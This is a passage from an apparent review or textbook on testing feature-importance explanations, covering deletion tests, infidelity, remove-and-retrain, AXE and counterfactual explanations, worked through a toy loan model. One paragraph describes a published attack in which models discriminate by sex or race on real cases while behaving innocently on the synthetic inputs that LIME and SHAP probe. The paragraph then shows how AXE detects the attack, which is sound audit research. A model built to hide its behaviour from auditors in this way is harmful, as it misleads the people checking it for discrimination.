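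Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had caused the change in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP scored 0.520, although GPT-2's preference had shifted in the expected direction in 77% of those cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, leaving no single feature for SHAP to identify.

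## How do you test whether an importance score is right?

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested importance scores by changing features inside GPT-2 and measuring the effect on its next-word prediction. Most tests similarly change something the explanation mentions, run the model again, and compare the result with what the explanation implies. They differ in what they change, what they put in its place, and which result counts as success. These differences are large enough that opposite explanations of the same prediction can each score better on a different test.

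### Removing the named features, or keeping only those

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of the most common tests in 2020, for models that classify text. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, and R the set of features that the explanation names. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with everything except R removed)

High comprehensiveness is evidence that the prediction depended on the named features, and low sufficiency is evidence that those features were enough to produce it.

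Take again the loan model, score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·J, and the applicant with a high income (I = 1), a steady job (J = 1) and a long address history (A = 1), which the model ignores. The score is 0.8. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the results are:

| Features named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| J | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | 0 | 0.6 |
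| I and J | 0.6 | 0 |
| I and A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| I, J and A | 0.6 | 0 |

An explanation that names only I gets the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. Both results are correct because the formula multiplies I by J, so removing either one lowers the score to 0.2, and keeping only one leaves it there. The pattern reverses for a model in which either one is enough, such as score = 0.2 + 0.6·max(I, J). The score then stays at 0.8 whether I is removed or is the only one kept, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0 and a perfect sufficiency of 0.

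The last row of the table shows a weakness of both tests. Adding A to an explanation that already names I and J changes neither number, so an explanation can include a feature the model ignores and still get the best possible result. Testers limit this problem by comparing explanations of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the results over explanations that named the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

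A deletion curve applies the same idea to a complete ranking. The tester removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on, recording the score each time. One summary of the curve is the average fall:

average fall = [1/(L + 1)] · Σ [s(x) − s(x with the top k features removed)], for k = 0 to L

Samek and colleagues, who proposed this measure for image classifiers, replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. An insertion curve instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a good ranking makes the score recover quickly.

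For the loan applicant, the two curves can differ on whether one ranking is better than another. The rankings I, J, A and I, A, J both have an average fall of 0.45, because removing I first causes the entire fall. If insertion starts with all three features at 0, the average score as features are restored is 0.5 for I, J, A but only 0.35 for I, A, J, which restores the useless feature A before the useful feature J.

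When the data is a table of numbers, testers often add random noise to features instead of removing them, then measure the average absolute change in the model's output. This change is called the prediction gap on important features (PGI) when they add noise to the top-ranked features, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) when they add it to the rest. PGI should be large and PGU should be small.

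### Predicting the size of the change

The tests above check a set or a ranking of features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, checks the scores themselves. It treats them as a forecast of how much the output will fall. If φ is the list of scores and Δ the amount subtracted from each feature, then

infidelity = average of (φ·Δ − [s(x) − s(x − Δ)])²

where φ·Δ means multiplying each score by the change in its feature and adding up the results. Lower is better. The average runs over whatever changes the tester chooses to make, and this choice can decide which explanation wins:

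| Scores for I, J and A | Setting one feature to 0 at a time | Setting all three to 0 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients: 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley: 0.225, 0.225, 0 | 0.094 | 0.023 |

The gradient exactly predicts the drop from removing one feature, but it predicts a drop of 1.2 from removing all three, when the real drop is 0.6. Integrated Gradients correctly predicts the drop from removing all three but underestimates the drop from removing each one alone.

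In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that once a tester has chosen the changes to make and the penalty for errors, some explanation method minimises that penalty by definition. With a squared penalty and random noise, that method is a form of LIME; as the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient; and with a suitably weighted choice of features to switch to their averages, it becomes SHAP. A good result may therefore only show that the explanation method and the test share the same assumptions. For example, Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluators check whether the scores add up to the change in output from the reference, a test that any method with the completeness property passes trivially.

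The change should also target what the score describes. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored the importance of GPT-2's feature activity at the last word of a sentence. The correlation between SHAP scores for the neural probe and the size of the effects was statistically significant when they changed the features at that word, but not when they changed them at every word.

### Inputs unlike the training data

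A sentence with half its words missing, or a photograph with grey squares over it, is usually unlike the data the model was trained on. Many researchers have worried about this, though not always for the same reason. One argument is that when accuracy falls after a removal, nobody can tell whether it fell because the model lost information it was using or because the input was strange.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found this argument too weak. For one trained model, they wrote, the cause is clear, because the prediction changed when someone replaced the features. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data about a feature. On an off-distribution input, the model's output, and therefore the score, depends heavily on factors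 the data did not determine, such as the network's random starting weights and its training settings.

They illustrate this with a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To score a word's importance, a tester replaces it with a mask symbol and records the change in output. Every score then depends on what the model outputs when the mask symbol is its only input. But the symbol never appeared in the training data, so the model could not have learned from the task what to output for it.

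Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether film reviews are positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy, reasoning that the method that preserves the most accuracy produces the least unusual inputs. The two best methods were substituting the mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to the removed words. Deleting the words and closing the gaps often did worse, as did replacing their internal representations with zeros, which lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask symbol did.

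To fill the gaps realistically, the fifth method used a second language model to propose likely words, and the testers combined the predictions over these proposals. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here because a plausible new word can itself be evidence for a different answer, but the result still gives reason to doubt that natural-looking inputs solve the problem. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, describe another difficulty. To test whether an image classifier uses the sky behind a camel, one could use a generative model to create a different sky, but that model may have its own biases and is just as hard to interpret as the classifier.

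### Training the model on altered inputs

Hase and colleagues preferred to change the training so that inputs with missing words were no longer off-distribution. For every example in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, while accuracy on inputs with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

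Training on altered inputs changed the test scores far more than it changed accuracy. The researchers produced explanations by random search, trying many random sets of words for each input and keeping the set that scored best on the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of these explanations was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on altered inputs. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency, where lower is better, worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues attribute these differences to ordinary models behaving strangely on off-distribution inputs, which makes it easier to find a set of words whose removal or retention pushes the model's confidence to one extreme. Much of the apparent quality of the explanations for ordinary models therefore came from how those models reacted to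 altered text.

Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, with both methods limited to the same number of model runs. LIME won most of the comparisons on comprehensiveness. Another method, which improved several random explanations in small steps, consistently beat random search. Hase and colleagues recommend it for models trained on altered inputs. Their reasoning is sound if sufficiency is exactly what the user wants to know, but anyone who chooses an explanation for its top sufficiency score can no longer cite that score as an independent check.

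This kind of training produces a different model, so explanations of that model apply to a lender's decisions only if the lender uses it. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that the training may not remove all influence of the random seed. Bhalla and colleagues try to stay closer to the original model. They start with a copy of the finished model and alternate between two steps. They find the smallest part of each image that preserves the output, then adjust the copy so that erasing the rest makes no difference, while keeping its outputs close to the original's.

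Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the idea into a definition. On their account, an explanation is faithful with respect to a stated family of interventions, meaning changes to the input or to the model's internal activity, if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance ξ, so that |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
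- Validity: the model's training covered interventions of that kind.

They use the conditions to find faults in existing methods. Gradients violate agreement because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know about larger ones. SHAP and similar methods violate validity when they fill in missing features with values that the training data didn't cover. Probes violate agreement because they can detect information that a model contains but doesn't use.

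Their own language model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for missing words because it was trained to fill in words hidden behind a mask symbol. They score a word by hiding it and recording the change in the output. The score therefore always matches the effect of hiding that word alone, but the scores of several words may not add up to the effect of hiding them together. In the loan model, for example, removing either I or J lowers the output by 0.6, and removing both also lowers it by 0.6, not 1.2.

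Validity is a reasonable requirement for learning what a model picked up from its data, but it is less suitable for an auditor. The previous section's model with the term 2J − A gives a score of 1.4 to an applicant with a high income, a steady job and a short address history. No past applicant fitted that description, so the validity condition would exclude the test that exposes the fault. But the next applicant may have just moved house, and the lender needs to know what the model will do.

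### Removing features and retraining

Another way to avoid alien inputs is to train a new model after each removal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed this procedure, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It works as follows for images:

1. Score the importance of every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30% of each image, with an uninformative value.
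3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for other percentages and other explanation methods, with several training runs each to average out chance.

A large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information needed for the task. Hooker and colleagues tried the procedure on a problem where they knew the true ranking of the features, and it correctly scored the reversed ranking poorly. On large image datasets, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared beat random choice, and both combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image.

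The procedure takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each, which required 120 networks. The researchers did not have the computing power to do this on ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs, so they used small ones instead. Integrated Gradients did poorly in the comparison, even though its inventors had proved that it satisfies certain conditions.

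A more basic limitation is that ROAR tests a new model. A lender who retrains without J, as in the previous section, loses no accuracy because A replaces it. Removing A also leaves accuracy at 80%, so the test does not distinguish a feature the original model uses from one it ignores. Only removing I lowers accuracy, to 65%, because the new model can do no better than chance among applicants with steady jobs. Hooker and colleagues noted that the retrained model is not the one the scores describe, and that accuracy may hold up because another feature carries the same information.

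This is normal in photographs, where neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy stayed at its original level until the researchers had removed 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP or a third method ranked highest. Methods that produce smooth maps did better. The researchers suspected that smoothness itself was the advantage, so they blurred the maps from their own method, and its result rose to match the best. Smoothness probably helps because following a smooth map removes whole regions, including informative neighbours that a speckled map would leave behind. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirmed a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test. Some of the published differences between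 methods may therefore reflect how blurry their maps are more than how well they describe the model.

You can also reverse the test by training a model on only the most important features. This has the same limitation. A model trained on I and J is right for 80% of applicants, and so is one trained on I and A.

### AXE: testing on real cases only

AXE, which Rawal and colleagues propose for tabular data, needs neither altered inputs nor a known correct explanation. Its premise is that important features should help someone predict what the model will do. For each case in a dataset, AXE proceeds in four steps:

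1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest for this case.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar cases in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for this case from its outputs for those k neighbours.
4. Record whether the prediction matches the model's actual output.

The AXE score is the share of matches. It uses the model's outputs, not the true outcomes, so it can be high even if the model is often wrong. Each case's neighbours are based on that case's explanation.

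Rawal and colleagues demonstrate AXE on a model with two features that outputs 1 whenever the first is positive and 0 otherwise. The data form four clusters, centred 2 units above or below zero on each feature. An explanation that names the first feature scores close to 1 because all the neighbours have the same output. One that names the second scores about 0.5 because half the neighbours lie on the other side of the boundary. It is harder to distinguish the two explanations with PGI. If the noise is small, no input crosses the boundary and both explanations score 0. If the noise is large enough for inputs to cross, many of them fall outside the clusters.

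The researchers also tested whether AXE, PGI and PGU could detect deliberately false explanations. They reproduced a known attack in which a model discriminates by sex or race on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so these methods attribute its predictions to a harmless decoy feature. They built ten such models from data on German loans, COMPAS risk scores and crime in US communities. A sound test should score the explanation that names the protected feature higher than those that name a decoy. PGI failed to do so for three models and PGU for seven, while AXE succeeded for all ten. On one of the loan models, PGI gave the true explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148, while AXE gave them 1.00 and 0.68.

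This is good evidence against relying on PGI or PGU when someone may have tampered with the model. It is weaker evidence for AXE in general, because the decoys all had AXE scores between 0.68 and 0.77 and so were easy to tell from the truth on real data. The loan model is a harder case. Applicants with the same values of I and A always received the same decision, so an explanation naming income and address history gets a perfect AXE score, as does one naming income and jobs. Rawal and colleagues require that a test not depend on how the model behaves away from real data, and J and A cannot be told apart on the lender's real data. AXE therefore measures how well the named features predict the model's outputs, and a feature can predict them without the model using it.

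### Models where part of the answer is known

Some tests look for explanations that must be wrong, without defining what a correct one would be. In the weight-randomisation test, the tester replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. Randomising destroys what the network learned, so an explanation that hardly changes cannot depend on what was learned. A method that only traced the outlines of objects in a photograph would fail. Passing proves little, however. A method that reported every gradient with the wrong sign would pass, because its scores would change with the weights.

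In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness, stability and complexity of explanations from LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time, on 32 datasets. They left out randomisation because it suits deep networks better than the simpler models common for tables. More accurate models did not always have better explanations. The quality of the explanations depended mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, so a method's good results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another.

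A more direct check is to explain a model whose workings the tester already knows. For a linear model, researchers often treat the coefficients as the true explanation and measure how well a method's ranking and signs agree with them. Rawal and colleagues object that these measures are very coarse. If a model has two features with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first higher gets a perfect score. The same explanation would also get a perfect score for coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature is almost irrelevant, and for 0.99 and 0.98, where it is almost as important as the first.

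Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows that even a fully known model can have more than one correct explanation. In the model that needs either a high income or a steady job, max(I, J), the smallest set of features sufficient for the successful applicant's score is {I}, or equally {J}. Shapley values split the credit evenly between I and J. Both kinds of explanation are correct, but a test that uses one as its answer key will mark the other wrong. Camburu instead built tests from a neural network whose decision process is partly visible, and used them to check three popular explanation methods on sentiment analysis. Such tests can catch definite errors without a complete answer key.

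Bhalla and colleagues use the data to define the correct answer as the "signal", the smallest part of an image that contains all the information about the label and leaves none in the rest. They build partly artificial images in which the signal is known, and they prove that, under certain conditions, erasing features recovers the signal only for models that are robust to losing everything else. The lender's data violate one of these conditions, that the signal must not be redundant. If the signal consisted of I and J, the remaining feature A would still carry information about repayment, so this definition requires the correct answer to include A, even though the loan model ignores it.

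Other researchers have checked these tests by comparing them with one another. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2020 Tomsett and co-authors applied methods psychologists use to check questionnaires, and found that different measures of faithfulness for image explanations did not measure the same thing. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover concluded that some such measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Rawal and colleagues report that random importance scores for neural networks did particularly well on PGI and PGU.

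### Choosing between tests that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that some of this disagreement would remain even if every test worked perfectly. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and an input for which all four are on, giving a score of 20. Switching off features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three sets of importance scores, using the top two features of each for comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

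| Importance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The tests favor different explanations. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves give a score of only 1. The model is fairly ordinary, since switching on a feature never lowers the score. Its features work in combination, as they do in the loan model.

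To show how these tests differ, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one by three choices. The first is which altered inputs to compare with the original. The second is how to assess the model's response to each altered input, for example by the fall in its score or by the error in a forecast. The third is how to combine the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve both assess the fall in the score, but comprehensiveness uses one altered input and the deletion curve uses a series. Infidelity also averages, but it assesses the error in the forecast. Eight common tests fit this description, and the rewritten versions rank explanations exactly as the originals do. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model as well as the input.

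These tests all check whether a claim about the model's behaviour is true, but an importance score does not specify which claim. "Income mattered" can mean that the prediction depended on income, that income was enough to produce it, or that the output would change by a certain amount without it. Once someone specifies which meaning is intended, the claim is either true or false. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests are neither rival theories of faithfulness nor noisy measurements of one quantity.

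In this framework, the "family of interventions" in Madsen and colleagues' proposed definition is a choice of altered inputs. They leave that choice to the user, but their validity condition restricts it to inputs the training covered. Agreement is a choice of assessment, and it suits scores that someone will use as forecasts better than a plain list of important words, which contains no predicted amounts.

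According to Shanklin and colleagues, three kinds of reasons can justify a choice of test: the form of the explanation and the question it answers, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. For example, a developer may suspect that a network relies on a coloured square in the corner of its images. Measuring comprehensiveness would test whether the predictions depend on the square, but measuring sufficiency would not. The reasons can conflict, as Shanklin and colleagues found when they applied them to lenders' refusal notices, and their framework has no rule for deciding which should prevail.

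## What do you learn by changing an input until the decision changes?

Comprehensiveness and similar tests remove the features an explanation names and measure how far the model's score falls. Another approach starts from the decision and searches for a change to the input that would reverse it. A counterfactual explanation gives such a change to the person affected. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that organisations should provide one for every automated decision about a person. In their example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The applicant could use this to understand the decision, to contest it (for example, if the income on file is wrong) or to get a different answer next time. The applicant would not have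 to understand how the model works, and the lender would not have to reveal it.

The loan model, score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·J, gives a score of 0.2 to an applicant with a high income, no steady job and a short address history (I = 1, J = 0, A = 0). Changing J to 1 raises the score to 0.8, above the approval threshold of 0.5, so the lender can say "with a steady job, you would have got the loan". Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by running it once. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) therefore describes such explanations as "always truthful" about the model. But the statement is about this applicant only, and someone with a low income would gain nothing from a steady job.

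### Finding the nearest change

Most decisions could be reversed in many ways, and a useful explanation describes a small change. The program that Wachter and colleagues proposed looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d is the distance from the original input x. The number λ sets how much missing the desired score counts compared with distance. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. They suggested measuring distance as

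d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far feature k typically lies from its median in the data. Suppose incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and the number of open accounts typically lies 2 from it. Raising an income by £5,000 then adds 0.5 to the distance, and closing two accounts adds 1. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours changes to only a few features, which are easier to explain.

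The choice of distance can determine whether an explanation makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the program changed race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the program proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The weighted distance above eliminated these nonsensical values. For one black student, the program now proposed raising the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and changing race to white, while leaving the grade average unchanged. The loan model has a similar problem, because the smallest change that raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5 sets J to 0.5, which would mean having half a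 steady job.

The final counterfactuals changed the race of both black students but of none of the three white students. This is evidence that the network's predictions for the black students depended on race, since a change with no effect on the prediction would only have moved the counterfactual further from the student's original data. Race may still have affected the white students' predictions, because a counterfactual may reveal only some of the features a decision depends on.

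The search can also fail. For an applicant with I = J = A = 0, all three slopes of the loan model are 0, so a search that started there and followed the slope would not move. Wachter and colleagues therefore start several searches from random values and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Offering several changes

The nearest change may be useless to the person who receives it. Mothilal and colleagues wrote a program called DiCE that searches for several different counterfactuals at once. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

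(1/k)·Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k)·Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂·det(K)

The loss penalises a counterfactual that doesn't produce the desired decision y. It drops to zero once the output is safely past the threshold, because pushing the output further would require needlessly large changes. The distance term keeps the counterfactuals close to the original input x, and the last term rewards variety. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the decision doesn't change back. Users can also set limits on a feature or prevent the program from changing it.

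On four datasets about income, credit and reoffending, nearly all the counterfactuals that DiCE returned were distinct and reversed the decision, even when the researchers asked for ten. On the COMPAS data, searches without the variety term found at most six for any defendant. Seeking variety also moved DiCE's counterfactuals further from the original input.

Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether a few counterfactuals could help someone predict the model's other decisions. They used a simple rule in place of a person, which gives each new case the decision of the most similar example it was given. With the original input and four counterfactuals from a dataset on incomes, the rule had an F1 score of 0.44 at identifying nearby cases that would get the other decision, compared with 0.19 for LIME. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. This is encouraging,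 but people may not generalise from examples as the rule does.

DiCE remains in use. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical AI, lists it alongside CFNOW, a program for tables, images and text. CFNOW first finds any change that reverses the decision, then improves on that change.

### Could the person make the change, and would it help?

"With a steady job, you would have got the loan" is a claim about the model, but an applicant may take it as advice. Advice would also imply that the applicant could get a steady job, and perhaps that having one would make them more likely to repay. Running the model with the changed input shows only that its decision would change.

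Some of DiCE's own examples are useless as advice. In one dataset, a model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high school education and a service job earned $50,000 a year or less. DiCE's first counterfactual for her was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. For a borrower predicted to default by another model, all four counterfactuals included a better loan grade, which the lender assigns. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, changing only race reversed the prediction of reoffending. The defendant can't change their race, but the result would be useful to an auditor looking for discrimination.

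Recourse is a change someone can make to get a different decision. One way to find it is to rule out impossible changes in advance. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) describes an earlier program, AR, that does this for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of the features. But a list of fixed features is not enough when features affect one another. Mothilal and colleagues checked DiCE's counterfactuals against the rules that nobody can lose a degree and nobody can gain one without getting older. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education broke one of these rules. The researchers filtered them out afterwards, but thought building such rules into the search would be more efficient.

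Even when a change is possible, making it can alter other features, so the new input differs from the one the explanation described. Suppose the lender's model used income (I) and address history (A) instead of income and jobs: score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·A. It would refuse someone with a low income and a long address history, and the lender could truthfully say that a high income would have secured the loan. The applicant then moves to another city for better-paid work. I is now 1, but A has dropped to 0, so the score is still 0.2.

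To predict this, the lender would need a causal model, which describes how changing one fact about a person changes others. Wachter and colleagues chose not to require one because such models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They added that someone who is only checking a file for mistakes doesn't need one, since a clerk can enter the wrong income without changing anything else. These are good reasons to leave causes out when the purpose is to understand or contest a decision, but much weaker ones when the purpose is advice. Wachter and colleagues accepted that doctors choosing a treatment might need a causal model.

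Establishing whether a change would improve the real outcome is harder still. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes risk. In one of their counterfactuals, a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. A patient cannot learn from this whether lowering insulin would prevent the disease. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) emphasises that methods such as DiCE search the trained model. They can therefore only reflect the associations it has learned, whether or not these are causal. With the loan model that uses A, an applicant who stayed at one address for long enough might be approved without becoming any more likely to repay.

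Advice can also affect other people. In the dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) studied what happens when people act on recourse, and concluded that minimising each person's effort neglects hidden harms to others. For example, if many applicants made the easiest change that won approval and then defaulted, the lender would bear the losses and might become stricter with later applicants. The promise that a given change will win approval also holds only while the lender keeps the same model.

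### Are important features necessary or sufficient?

Counterfactuals can also help check importance scores. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) ran two tests on highly ranked features. To test whether a feature's value was necessary for the decision, they let DiCE change only that feature and recorded how often it could reverse the decision. To test whether the value was sufficient, they kept it fixed, let DiCE change everything else, and recorded how much harder the decision became to reverse. This kind of sufficiency differs from the sufficiency score for deletion tests because DiCE gives the other features new values instead of removing them.

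The table applies both tests to two loan applicants.

| Feature | Necessary for approval (I = J = A = 1)? | Sufficient for approval? | Necessary for refusal (I = J = A = 0)? | Sufficient for refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | yes | no | no | yes |
| J | yes | no | no | yes |
| A | no | no | no | no |

For the approved applicant, a high income is necessary because the score falls to 0.2 without it, but it is not sufficient because losing the job also lowers the score to 0.2. For the refused applicant, no single change raises the score above 0.2, so a test that changes one feature at a time would make I and J look as irrelevant as A. Yet I and J are the two causes of the refusal, and changing both raises the score to 0.8. The sufficiency test does identify them, because either a low income or the lack of a steady job guarantees refusal whatever the other features are.

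Mothilal and colleagues started from a definition of cause, taken from Joseph Halpern's work on causation, that handles this case. It allows the tester to change other features first, provided the decision stays the same. The applicant is still refused if given a steady job, but a high income then reverses the decision, so the low income counts as a cause. The lack of a job also counts as a cause, by the same reasoning. However, checking every combination soon becomes impractical, and the experiments used the simpler test.

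The researchers took 200 cases from each of three datasets and tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked first, second and third. On German-Credit, a set of loan applicants with 20 features, changing any one of the top features reversed the decision in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing features outside the top three worked almost every time. Holding a top feature constant made almost no difference to DiCE's success on this dataset or on the one about incomes. On the LendingClub data, by contrast, the company's own loan grade dominated, and changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. But holding the top feature constant still reduced DiCE's success by less than 20 percentage points.

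These results do not show that LIME and SHAP were wrong about the models. On German-Credit, the comparison was between one feature and 17 that DiCE could change together. With 20 features in a model, few values are likely to guarantee a decision on their own. The necessity measure also counts distinct counterfactuals as a share of the number requested, so a yes-or-no feature, which has only one other value, can never score more than 25% when the researchers ask for four. This limit does not explain the low scores on German-Credit, which stayed below 50% even when the researchers asked for one counterfactual.

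An example from the same paper shows why changing a feature with low importance can reverse a decision. Suppose a model approves anyone for whom 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and an applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1. LIME and SHAP give x₁ much more importance because its weight is larger. But the total is 0.55, just above the threshold, so lowering x₂ to 0.49 reverses the decision. An importance score describes a feature's contribution to the output, but someone who wants a different decision also needs to know how close the output is to the threshold.

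A test on a model that predicted hospital admissions from 222 features gave stronger evidence against a ranking. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about 26% of cases, the third-ranked feature was the nurse's rating of urgency. The test compared single features with each other, so LIME's order was wrong as a guide to which change would reverse the decision.

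Researchers have also used counterfactuals to score feature importance. Mothilal and colleagues counted how often DiCE changed each feature, assuming that important features change more often. Conti, Parafita and Brando objected in *CID* (2025) that this count ignores how the changes are distributed. Their method generates one set of changed inputs that reverse the decision and another set that don't, then compares each feature's values in the two sets. A feature's score is 1 minus the overlap between its two distributions, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On two medical datasets, these scores did better than existing ones on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The method compares one feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination.

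### Rewriting text instead of erasing words

Erasing a word from a text can make a correct explanation look wrong. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu et al., 2021) gives the example of two sentences that are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". A model labels the first positive and the second negative, and an explanation correctly names the last word as the reason in each case. Once a tester erases that word, the sentences are the same, so the model must give them the same label. One of the two predictions therefore does not change, and the test counts its explanation as a failure. Replacing "good" with "bad" avoids the problem.

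They therefore searched for new values of the named features that would reverse the prediction, and scored each explanation method by

share of predictions reversed / average distance of the changes

To check the counterfactual score, they used logistic regression models whose important features they could read off, and ranked six explanation methods by how many of those features each found. On income data, the counterfactual score put all six in the correct order, while comprehensiveness ranked LIME too low. On film reviews, the counterfactual score only swapped the two worst methods. With six methods to rank, the tests differed by only a few swaps. For the reviews, the search changed the numbers that represent a word inside the model, and the new numbers may not correspond to any real word.

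Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model, the editor, to write realistic replacements. They trained editors by hiding 5% to 50% of the words in a text and having the editor restore the original from the remaining words and the label. The test then works as follows:

1. An importance method ranks the words in a text by their influence on the predictor, the model under study.
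2. The tester hides the top 10% of words and asks the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the predictor's second-choice label.
3. If the predictor's answer does not change, the tester hides another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

A method does well if the editor needs to replace few words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, one that they had trained for each classification task and a general-purpose one trained to follow instructions. The table gives the average percentage of words hidden by the end of the test, using the smallest of three editors, for short film reviews and for news articles with four possible topics.

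| Method | Task-trained, reviews | Task-trained, news | General-purpose, reviews | General-purpose, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Erasing one word at a time | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

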